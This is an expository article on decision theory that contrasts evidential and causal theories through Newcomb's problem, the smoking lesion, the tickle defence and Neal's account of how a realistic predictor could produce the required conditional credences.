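# Conditional and unconditional probabilities in decision theory, and whether predictor problems are fair tests of belief

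## Probabilities, choices and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. In most versions, she should weight the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and pick the option with the highest weighted average. But this leaves open whether to use unconditional probabilities, which are how likely something is overall, or conditional ones, which are how likely it is given that she takes a particular option. The difference is harmless in many everyday decisions, but it matters a great deal when her choice is evidence about something it does not cause. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has forecast her choice and acted on the forecast before she makes it. In some later variants the predictor responds to what the agent believes, and philosophers disagree about whether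 either kind of problem is a fair test of rationality.

### Credence and conditional credence

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports a credence of about 0.8 that the number 37 bus goes to Waverley station, and of about 0.95 that there are buses from Waverley to the airport. Two people can have different credences that a die will land six without either being wrong, but if they disagree about its objective chance of landing six, at least one is wrong. The standard assumption is that a rational agent's credences obey the rules of probability. Logically necessary propositions get credence 1, and the credence that one or the other of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their credences, so someone with credence 0.3 that it is 8°C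 outside should have credence 0.7 that it is not.

These are unconditional credences: they take in everything the agent now believes and suppose nothing further. A conditional credence is how likely she thinks one thing is on the supposition that another is true. Schwarz is fairly confident that tomorrow will be warmer than 4°C, but not at all confident of it on the supposition that it will snow. The usual notation for the credence in A on the supposition of B is C(A|B), and the ratio formula ties it to unconditional credences:

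C(A|B) = C(A and B) / C(B), provided C(B) is greater than 0.

We can picture credence as a quantity of stuff spread over all the ways the world might be. Supposing B means setting aside every possibility in which B is false, then asking what share of the remaining stuff lies where A is true. If an agent has credence 0.3 in snow, 0.6 in wind and 0.2 in both, her credence in snow conditional on wind is 0.2/0.6, or one third, while her credence in wind conditional on snow is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. It is easy to get the order wrong when the subject is a predictor's accuracy. The formula is undefined if C(B) is 0, which is awkward when B is an option the agent is sure she will reject.

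An agent can also suppose something in more than one way. If Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, somebody else did, because the play exists. But if Shakespeare *hadn't* written it, probably nobody would have. The ratio formula covers the "did not" kind of supposition, where the agent keeps her knowledge that the play exists and works out what else must be true, but not the "hadn't" kind, where she sets aside whatever she believes Shakespeare's writing it caused.

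### Options, states and expected utility

An option, or act, is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world might be that determines the outcome when combined with the chosen option. In one of Schwarz's examples, you find a mushroom that is either a delicious paddy straw or a deadly death cap. The options are to eat it or leave it, and the states are the two kinds of mushroom it might be.

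Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. It can reflect anything she cares about, not just money or selfish advantage. What she should do depends on how far apart the outcomes are, so utilities must measure those gaps as well as rank the outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson's encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains the usual way to do this. Suppose you would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If you would be just as happy with a sure trip to Bangkok as with a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so a negative utility only means that the outcome ranks below the chosen zero.

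The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by the agent's credences in the states:

EU(A) = C(S₁) × U(A and S₁) + … + C(Sₙ) × U(A and Sₙ).

Suppose you assign a probability of 0.8 to the mushroom being a paddy straw and 0.2 to it being a death cap. Eating it has a utility of 1 if it is a paddy straw and −100 if it is a death cap, while going hungry has a utility of −1 either way. The expected utility of eating it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, which is lower than −1, so you should not eat it even though it is probably a paddy straw.

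The credences in this formula are unconditional. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* credits this way of evaluating acts to the statistician L. J. Savage, author of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It implies the dominance principle, on which one option is preferable to another if it has a better outcome in every state. Both options get the same weights, so the one with the larger number in every column must have the larger average, whatever the weights are.

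### How a fixed probability can mislead

That last step is where things can go badly wrong. Schwarz describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She would like to pass, and she would also like to have some fun. Her utilities are these:

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, so the student concludes that she shouldn't study, whether or not she is going to pass.

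Savage's formula seems to back her up. Let p be her credence that she will pass, and use it in both rows. Studying comes to 9p − 8 and not studying to 7p − 2. The gap in favour of not studying is 6 − 2p, which is never less than 4, so no value of p can rescue studying. But the student also thinks that she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and only a 0.2 chance if she doesn't. Give each row its own numbers and the result flips:

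- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

It helps to see where a single p would come from. By the law of total probability, an unconditional credence is an average of conditional ones:

C(S) = C(S|A) × C(A) + C(S|not A) × C(not A).

If the student thinks she is equally likely to study or not, her credence that she will pass is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. That is a reasonable estimate of her overall chance of passing, but it is the wrong probability for either row of the table. It makes studying look worse than it is, because it includes the possibility that she doesn't study, and makes not studying look better than it is, because it includes the possibility that she does. With 0.55 in both rows, studying comes to −3.05 and not studying to 1.85.

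Savage knew about the problem. As Titelbaum explains, he required that the acts and states in a decision problem be independent of each other, which rules out the student's table before any calculation starts. She has to find states that her studying does not affect. One way is to sort the possibilities by how the exam would respond to her work. Assuming that studying never makes her fail an exam she would otherwise have passed, there are three:

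| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if she studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Fixed credences now cause no problem. Studying comes to 0.1 and not studying to −0.6, as before. Not studying no longer dominates, because it does worse than studying in the middle column.

Dominance reasoning needs a condition of this kind as much as Savage's formula does. Titelbaum gives an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A nation is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons or disarm, and it knows that its rival will follow its lead. War is worse if both sides have the weapons (−100 against −50), and peace is worse too (0 against 50), because of accidents and the like. So disarming dominates. A believer in deterrence will reject this argument because she thinks the chance of war is 0.1 if the nation arms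 and 0.8 if it disarms. With those probabilities, arming has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30. She may be wrong about deterrence, but the dominance argument gives her no reason to think so, because it leaves out the effect she believes arming has on the chance of war.

Jeffrey's own remedy, published in 1965, was to drop the requirement that states be independent of acts and let the probabilities of the states vary with the option. He pointed out that people often frame decisions using states that depend on their acts, and worried that an agent might not always be able to find independent ones.

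The states in a decision table can be independent of the acts logically, probabilistically or causally. Logical independence is too weak. The student's original table has it, because she could pass or fail whether or not she studies, but the table is still flawed. A state S is probabilistically independent of an act A if C(S|A) = C(S), meaning that supposing the act doesn't change how likely the agent thinks the state is. S is causally independent of A if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. The student's states are neither probabilistically nor causally independent of her acts, which is why her mistake is easy to diagnose.

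One event can be evidence for another without causing it. As Weirich notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it doesn't cause that result. Savage's theory does not settle whether states must be probabilistically or causally independent of acts. Briggs remarks in the lecture notes *Causal Decision Theory* that Savage's framework has no good way even to state the probabilistic version. In that framework, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, and credences attach to states, so there is no obvious place for C(S|A), the credence in a state given an act.

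### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb came up with the problem in 1960, and Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps the contents. A predictor has already forecast which she would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

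| | $1,000,000 in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's version, the predictor had never been wrong as far as the agent knew. Later writers tend to give its accuracy as a number. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, use 90%, and the puzzle does not require the predictor to be close to perfect.

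Whether taking one box is evidence that it contains a million depends on what the 90% is a percentage of. It is usually taken to mean that the predictor is right about 90% of the people who take one box and also about 90% of the people who take two. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) makes this an explicit condition of the problem. A high overall success rate would not guarantee it. Suppose 95 in every 100 people take both boxes, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing every time. The forecasts are 95% accurate, but they are wrong about every one-boxer, so taking one box is no evidence that there is a million in it.

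Neal adds conditions that most discussions leave unsaid. Nothing else the agent knows about herself should change how accurate she takes the predictor to be, conditional on her choice. For instance, having hated her decision theory course can't make her unusually hard to predict. She has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, but nothing she thinks or does can change what is in them, because there is no influence backwards in time. She cares only about the money from this one choice, not about building a reputation for a later round, and she values each extra dollar as much as the last.

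### Two sets of numbers

Suppose that the agent hasn't made up her mind but leans towards taking both boxes. She is 30% confident that she will one-box. How likely is it, by her lights, that the million is there? The law of total probability gives the answer:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34.

Her credences in the four ways things could turn out look like this:

| | She one-boxes | She two-boxes | Total |
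|---|---|---|---|
| Million in the box | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Box empty | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

The ratio formula recovers the conditional credences from the table. Her credence in the million is 0.27/0.30, or 0.9, conditional on one-boxing and 0.07/0.70, or 0.1, conditional on two-boxing. Both are correct, as is her unconditional credence of 0.34, and all three are consistent with each other.

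As she deliberates, her unconditional credence in the million can change while her credences conditional on one-boxing and on two-boxing stay at 0.9 and 0.1. If her confidence that she will one-box rises from 30% to 60%, her unconditional credence in the million rises from 0.34 to 0.58. The contents of the box have not changed, but she has learned something about herself. Since the predictor is good at predicting what people like her will do, that is evidence about what the predictor did.

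The probabilities of the million conditional on each choice don't change with the agent's confidence in what she will choose, because the 90% is the probability of a correct forecast given her choice. Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, instead defines the 90% as the probability that you one-box given that the predictor forecast it, and likewise for two-boxing. Oddly, an agent who is 30% confident that she will one-box would then have to be 25% confident that the forecast was one-boxing (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3). Her credence in the million would be 0.75 conditional on one-boxing and about 0.04 conditional on two-boxing, and both figures would change whenever her confidence in her own choice did.

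On the usual reading, the agent can fill in the payoff table in two ways. If she uses the same credence for the million in both rows, two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, whatever that credence is. If she uses 0.9 in the one-boxing row and 0.1 in the two-boxing row, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. Using a single credence seems to repeat the mistake of the student, who ignored how her chance of passing varied with her choice. The cases differ, though, because studying helps a student to pass, while taking one box does nothing to put a million dollars in it. Schwarz observes that each side accuses the other of making something like the student's mistake. Which side is right depends on whether she went wrong by ignoring what her choice would be evidence of or by ignoring what it would cause.

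## The evidential view: condition on the option

Evidential decision theory uses conditional credences. To evaluate an option, the agent supposes that she takes it and asks how well things are then likely to go. She takes into account everything her choice would be evidence of, including things it would not cause. The standard version is Jeffrey's.

### Options as news

In Savage's theory, acts, states and outcomes are three different kinds of thing. Jeffrey treated them all as propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. An agent can have a credence in any proposition and can also want it to be true. "I study tonight" is then like "it rains tonight", except that she can make it true. Steele and Stefánsson note in *Decision Theory* that the agent in this theory views her own options almost as a third person would, which some may count as a weakness.

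On Jeffrey's account, the value of a proposition is the average of the values of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true. For an option A, this gives

V(A) = Σ C(S|A) × U(A and S),

where Σ means that we work out the product for each state S and add up the results. The only change from Savage's formula is that C(S|A) has taken the place of C(S). Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, describes the weight as "my confidence in the outcome if I take the option". V(A) measures how welcome it would be to learn that A is true, and Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, speaks of an action's "news-bearing" significance. An agent who follows Jeffrey picks the option whose choice would be the best news.

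The formula works with any set of states that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility. The student can keep her original table, with its columns for passing and failing, because the weights already allow for the effect of studying. Dividing the states more finely doesn't change the result. If she splits "I pass" into "I pass easily" and "I just scrape through", the value of studying and passing is already the average of the values of those two outcomes.

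She can even leave out the states and just list the possible outcomes of each option. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz describes a choice between £10 for sure and a coin toss that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails. Nobody will toss the coin if you take the £10, so it is hard to say what the states are. But the values are easy to work out. The first option is worth £10, and the second is worth 0.5 × £20 + 0.5 × £0 = £10.

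Evidentialists also like that the formula contains no causal notions. C(S|A) is a ratio of two credences, so it doesn't depend on an account of causation, which philosophers have never agreed on. Schwarz quotes Bertrand Russell's wish to expel the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. The theory also requires little of the agent's preferences. Its distinctive requirement, called averaging, is that no proposition should be better than all the ways it could be true, or worse than all of them.

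### Newcomb's problem on the evidential view

With a predictor that is right 90% of the time about each group, the values in Newcomb's problem are these:

- One-box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-box: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So the agent should take one box. Two-boxing still pays $1,000 more in each column of the usual table, but the evidentialist thinks this is no more relevant than the student's discovery that not studying was better in each of hers. We can also draw up the table with different states:

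| | Forecast right (0.9) | Forecast wrong (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither option dominates. The forecast is 90% likely to be right whichever option she chooses, so the states are probabilistically independent of the options, and Savage's own formula gives expected values of $900,000 and $101,000. A causal decision theorist will object that the states aren't causally independent of the options, because the forecast is already in place and whether it is right depends on what she does.

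The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for one-boxing to come out ahead. If it is right with probability R about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is better whenever R is greater than 0.5005. Equivalently, one-boxing is better if C(million|one-box) exceeds C(million|two-box) by more than 0.001, because a gap of that size is worth $1,000. If the big prize were only ten times the small one, R would have to be above 0.55.

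Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take only one.

### Which conditional credence?

The evidential recommendation depends on two conditional credences, C(million|one-box) and C(million|two-box). Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that the predictor's overall success rate doesn't determine either of them. If the agent knows that the predictor always forecasts two-boxing, both credences are 0, however often the predictor is right. One-boxing is then worth nothing and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so even an evidentialist should take both boxes.

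Levi concluded that the usual statement of Newcomb's problem leaves the answer open. The point is easy to overlook. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose first reaction was that almost everyone would obviously take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast two-boxing for everybody and be right about 90% of the time. (Stalnaker later admitted to having been wrong about people.)

Separate success rates for the two groups still aren't enough, because they are an outside observer's statistics. The agent needs her own credences, based on everything she knows, which usually includes things about herself that the observer doesn't know. A commenter on the forum post *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory* imagines a robot that controls a fire alarm. Ringing alarms are correlated with fires, so if the robot treats that correlation as its conditional credence, it will switch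 the alarm off to make a fire less likely. The commenter counts this against evidential decision theory. An evidentialist can reply that the robot has used the wrong credence, because if it keeps track of which button it pressed, the silence that follows is no evidence about fires.

Neal's condition that nothing the agent knows about herself should affect the predictor's reliability fills this gap. If B is everything she knows, then

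C(forecast right|one-box and B) = C(forecast right|two-box and B) = R.

A predictor's success rate can easily differ from an agent's conditional credence. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra is right about 99% of the contestants on a game show. One contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and Cassandra has asked her only whether she is one. The student knows that nearly all her fellow students favour taking both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is almost certainly empty, and her choice tells her nothing more about what is in it. The 99% figure is accurate for the contestants as a group, but she can't use it as her own conditional credence.

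### The smoking lesion

The best-known objection to the evidential view is a case that *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) credits to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, writing in 1980. Imagine that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, some people have a lesion that tends to make them smoke and also tends to give them cancer. (Tobacco companies once promoted a similar story about a gene.) You would enjoy smoking, but you care much more about not getting cancer. Schwarz gives these utilities:

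| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

Suppose your credence in getting cancer is 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you don't. The value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and the value of not smoking is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. So it seems an evidentialist should give up smoking. But you are sure that giving up won't protect you, and smoking is better by 1 whether or not you get cancer. The philosopher David Lewis dismissed the evidentialist's reasoning as "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news".

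Opinion is much less divided about the smoking case than about Newcomb's problem. Neal knows of nobody who thinks you shouldn't smoke in it. The same goes for a case from Price that *Egan and Agents* discusses, in which a chocolate lover named Coco learns that eating chocolate doesn't cause migraines. A pre-migraine state causes both the migraine and the craving for chocolate, so it would be silly for Coco to give up chocolate to avoid migraines.

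*Egan and Agents* also offers a diagnosis. To compare the options, Coco has to suppose each of them in turn. If he is in the pre-migraine state, supposing that he eats the chocolate correctly leads him to expect a migraine, but supposing that he abstains leads him to expect, falsely, that he will escape one. If he isn't in that state, supposing that he eats the chocolate is what misleads him. Either way, he can know in advance that half of the comparison is wrong. The paper's remedy is for him to pretend, when he decides, that the two conditional credences are equal. That gives the answer most people want, but it has him act on credences he doesn't hold.

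### The tickle defence

Evidentialists have another reply that doesn't change the formula. A lesion would presumably get someone to smoke by making her want to. She can notice that desire, and once she has, actually smoking may give her no further evidence about the lesion.

Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose that half of a group of 1,600 people crave cigarettes:

| | Smokers | Smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers who get cancer |
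|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crave cigarettes | 720 | 630 | 80 | 70 |
| Don't crave them | 80 | 10 | 720 | 90 |
| Everyone | 800 | 640 | 800 | 160 |

In Schwarz's example, 80% of all smokers get cancer, compared with 20% of all non-smokers. Among people with the craving, the rate is 7 in 8 whether or not they smoke. If someone feels the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence that she will get cancer. Her credence in cancer should be 0.875 either way, so smoking is worth −7.75 and not smoking is worth −8.75. She should smoke, and the evidential formula gives the same result.

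The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this argument, which goes by the name of the tickle defence. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, traces the name to a thought experiment in which the agent feels a tickle in the little finger just in case the predictor has put the million in the box. Real agents don't get such convenient tickles, but Eells thought they had something just as good, namely knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. Call a full description of these T, and let L be the proposition that the agent has the lesion. Khan sets out the argument in steps, which for the smoking case go like this:

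1. The lesion can affect whether she smokes only through her beliefs and desires. Given T, then, the lesion makes no difference to how likely she is to smoke: C(smoke|T and L) = C(smoke|T and not L).
2. She knows her own beliefs and desires, so C(T) = 1 and T drops out: C(smoke|L) = C(smoke|not L).
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so smoking is no evidence of the lesion: C(L|smoke) = C(L|don't smoke).
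4. Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the lesion. So C(cancer|smoke) = C(cancer|don't smoke).

Philosophers say that T "screens off" the smoking from the lesion. The screening doesn't have to be perfect. With Schwarz's utilities, smoking has the higher value if the gap between the two credences in cancer is below 0.1.

The forum post *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* suggests a good way to check whether an agent has the credences that a puzzle assigns to her. People who go to the doctor are more likely to be ill than people who stay at home, and some critics have said that an evidentialist should therefore stay at home. But suppose you are in the waiting room and someone offers you a bet on whether you are ill. If you would not bet on being ill at worse odds than you would have accepted before you set out, the statistic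 about patients was never your conditional credence, and the evidential formula gives you no reason to avoid the doctor.

This is a strong reply to the medical examples, but its conclusion is limited. As Ahmed remarks in an earlier book, if you can feel the tickle, you aren't in a real smoking lesion problem, so we can't use the case to decide which decision theory is correct. A real one requires a lesion that affects people's choices without their noticing.

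Ahmed thinks it would be absurd for a lesion to work by changing how people make decisions rather than what they want. Any realistic lesion would also cause smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them evidential and causal reasoning recommend the same choice. Neal replies with a story in which everyone has heard of it. Everyone has the same beliefs and would like to smoke, and the lesion makes people more likely to use a decision rule that tells them to smoke. They can't tell from a craving whether they have the lesion, so the decision to smoke is evidence of cancer. Neal admits that this is implausible, though not much more so than the original lesion. Neal would smoke anyway, but an evidentialist seems to have to abstain.

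### Does the defence reach Newcomb's problem?

Eells thought that this screening also works in Newcomb's problem. The predictor must have picked up on something about the agent that also leads to her choice. If it affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what those are, her choice is no further evidence about the box. The two conditional credences are then equal, and she should take the extra $1,000. But the screening has to be far more thorough than in the smoking case, because one-boxing still comes out ahead if the credences differ by even 0.002.

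Jeffrey reached the same conclusion by a different argument. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, cases like Newcomb's convinced Jeffrey that the best choice isn't always the one with the highest V. He added a requirement that the choice be ratifiable, which roughly means that it should still look best on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. If she has decided to take one box, she is confident that the million is there, but she would expect to get $1,000 more by taking both. So only two-boxing is ratifiable.

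Simon Huttegger, whose work Khan examines, thought that neither Eells nor Jeffrey had explained how the agent comes to know her own mind well enough. He turned to a model of deliberation by Skyrms, in which the agent keeps recalculating the value of each option and becomes more confident that she will take whichever is currently ahead. This process alone doesn't lead an evidentialist to take both boxes. If she starts out undecided, she will probably end up taking one. Huttegger therefore added a second process, in which her two conditional credences move towards each other as she learns about herself. Once they meet, she prefers two boxes. But if she thinks the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does, they will never meet, however long she reflects.

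Khan finds that Huttegger's model doesn't always make evidential and causal decision theory agree, even when the credences converge. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to whichever city he predicted she would be in. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1. On one natural way of filling in the model, an evidentialist who thinks Death is equally reliable in both cities ends up certain to stay. A sophisticated causal decision theorist would instead use a random device to decide, fleeing with a probability of about 0.47.

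Extending the defence to Newcomb's problem raises a more basic difficulty. Everyone who faces the problem is supposed to want the money and understand the set-up, so differences in their beliefs and desires can't explain why some take one box and others take two. The explanation must involve how they reason. Eells denied that a common cause could affect which decision rule a rational agent uses. Neal objects that if all the participants were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice, and the predictor would have no differences to predict. Besides, people have thought carefully about this problem for decades and still use different rules.

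So the answer depends on what the predictor bases its prediction on. If it uses only the agent's initial inclination, she can notice that inclination herself, and Ahmed agrees that she should then take both boxes on either theory. If it uses something that affects how her deliberation will end, she may not find out what that is until she has decided.

### Could a rational agent have these credences?

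Some philosophers doubt that anyone could be in this position. In 2018, José Luis Bermúdez examined several supposedly real-life Newcomb problems and argued that none qualified. He challenged those who think the problem should change our minds about evidential decision theory to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could have the conditional credences it requires. Stipulating that the predictor has mysterious powers isn't enough.

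Neal's answer starts with a simplified version in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. You know that either 80% or 20% of the population would take one box, but you have no idea which. If one-boxers are the majority, everyone's opaque box contains a million, and otherwise everyone's is empty. If you think of yourself as a typical member of the population, your own choice is evidence about the majority. By the ratio formula, your credence in the million on the supposition that you take one box is

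(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Conditional on your taking both boxes, the probability is 0.2. Like the predictor that always forecasts two-boxing, this one makes the same forecast every time, but you don't know which. An observer who knew would see that it has no skill, yet you still have the conditional credences that the evidential argument requires.

For the standard problem, Neal's predictor sorts people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course. Suppose there are two categories, the first containing 80% of the population and the second 20%. In the first, 5% of people would take one box, and in the second, 55% would. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, it can forecast one-boxing for everyone in the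 second category and for a random 13.9% of people in the first, which gives 77% accuracy for each group.

The predictor would need to know how people in each category really choose, and asking them hypothetical questions wouldn't be reliable. Neal's solution is to trick people. The predictor runs fake trials, with false evidence of its accuracy, and adjusts the accuracy it claims until it can actually achieve it. This would be expensive and unethical, but it needs no new technology. (Neal thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts, which would change the problem.)

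In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, though no such program existed. Sixty-five percent of them took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

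Whether the participants should have the right credences depends on how much they know. If you know your category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it, you learn nothing more about the box from your choice. If you don't know your category, perhaps because it depends on your brain volume or your genes, your credence that the forecast is right should match the predictor's accuracy. In an intermediate case, you know your category but not what people in it tend to do, so your own choice is a clue.

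Neal calculates what you should believe in several such cases, assuming a predictor that is right 70% of the time. With two categories of equal size and no other relevant information, your credence that the forecast is right should be exactly 0.7, whichever option you take. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, it should be about 0.72 in the larger and 0.63 in the smaller. Private knowledge can lower your credence further. In one example, it falls to 0.56 because you have a trait that the predictor doesn't know about and only 20% of people share.

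That is well short of 0.7, so by Neal's standard the case isn't a proper Newcomb problem. But the figure is far above 0.5005, so the evidential and causal theories still disagree about what you should do. They disagree even in Neal's most lopsided example, in which you have strong views about how people in your category choose. There, your credence in the million should be about 0.77 if you take one box and 0.71 if you take both. The gap is only 0.06, but it makes one-boxing worth about $55,000 more on the evidential formula.

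These calculations do a good deal to answer Bermúdez's challenge, although they rely on simple assumptions about people's prior beliefs, and a real person knows a great many things about herself. Neal accepts that it is an empirical question whether anyone could set up such a problem in practice, but argues that it is enough if we can easily imagine it. One scenario is a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in their religion, their reading and what they eat. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and is right 80% of the time. As you reach for both boxes, you think the opaque one is probably empty, but you don't know which fact about you the predictor used.

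## The causal view: weigh the causal possibilities without conditioning on the option

A causal decision theorist can accept all of these conditional credences and still take both boxes. On this view, the student who decided not to study went wrong by ignoring the effects of studying, and it doesn't matter what studying would be evidence of. Like evidential decision theory, causal decision theory lets the prospects differ between options, but only where the agent thinks her choice would affect them. Neal, who argues that someone could really face Newcomb's problem, thinks you should take both boxes in the Norwegian and Italian town.

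### Dependency hypotheses

David Lewis gave the theory a general formula in a 1981 paper. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. She usually doesn't know which one is true, so she spreads her credence over several. The value of an option A is then

U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(A and K),

where K runs over the dependency hypotheses and V is Jeffrey's measure of value.

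The student's second table was already of this kind, since each column (she passes either way, she passes only if she studies, she fails either way) describes how her result depends on her work. The middle column captures the effect of studying, so the probabilities of the columns can stay the same in both rows. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser divides all her credence between two hypotheses: the million is there whatever she takes, or the box is empty whatever she takes. One-boxing would make sense on a third hypothesis, that the million would be there if she took one box and not if she took both. But she is sure that nothing she does now can affect the contents, so she gives this hypothesis credence 0.

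Jeffrey's formula works with any set of states, including these:

V(A) = Σ C(K|A) × V(A and K).

So the two theories differ in a single term. Lewis, in a passage Neal quotes, called it "essential" to use C(K) and not C(K|A). Conditioning on one-boxing raises the agent's credence in the hypothesis that the million is there whatever she does, and this raises the value of one-boxing in the evidential formula.

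This means the causal theorist can't choose any states she likes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Lewis noticed that if each state groups together possibilities of equal value, every option gets the same expected utility. A student whose states were "things go well" and "things go badly" would calculate the same expected utility for studying and not studying. The causal theorist also can't use the table that sorted Newcomb's problem by whether the forecast was right or wrong, because its columns aren't dependency hypotheses.

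### What would happen if she chose it

An older version of the theory uses counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something were the case. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin with the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. If A □→ O means "if I were to do A, outcome O would result", the value of an option is

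U(A) = Σ C(A □→ O) × V(O).

The causal theory has to exclude the "backtracking" reading, on which if she were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and so the million would be there. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes the usual way to exclude it, which is to imagine a world that matches ours until the choice, or until shortly before it, then let her choose A and see what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates backtracking with someone at the edge of a cliff, who should not reason that if she were to jump, she would be wearing a parachute.

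Suppose an agent expects to take both boxes and has a credence of only 0.01 that the million is there. The causal values are:

- One-box: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000
- Two-box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If her credence is 0.34, as in the earlier example, taking one box is worth $340,000 and taking both is worth $341,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever her credence, so she can decide without settling on one, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the difference. The philosopher Howard Sobel argued that even a perfect predictor wouldn't change this. Someone who takes one box is then certain to get a million, but she would still have got $1,001,000 by taking both.

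The counterfactual formula can misvalue options whose outcomes depend on chance. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If you take the bet, you will lose either $99 or $100. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, each gets credence 0, and the formula values the bet at 0, the same as refusing it. Lewis avoided this by letting dependency hypotheses specify what the chances would be. Brian Skyrms got much the same result with hypotheses about the factors outside the agent's influence.

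Philosophers disagree about whether causal decision theory is about causes or counterfactuals. Brian Hedden has argued that a counterfactual decision theory would be different from the causal one, and better. Gallow replies that the founders of causal decision theory all accepted counterfactual versions of it, but differed over how to read the counterfactuals and how much is settled about what would happen. Their formulas agree whenever the assumptions behind the simpler ones hold.

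Sobel and James Joyce used a method called imaging. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, describe it roughly as moving credence from the possibilities in which the agent doesn't take an option to similar ones in which she does. The agent who is 30% confident that she will one-box has a credence of 0.07 that she will two-box with the million there and 0.63 that she will two-box with the box empty. She discards these credences when she conditions on one-boxing, but when she images on it, she moves each to the one-boxing possibility with the same contents in the box.

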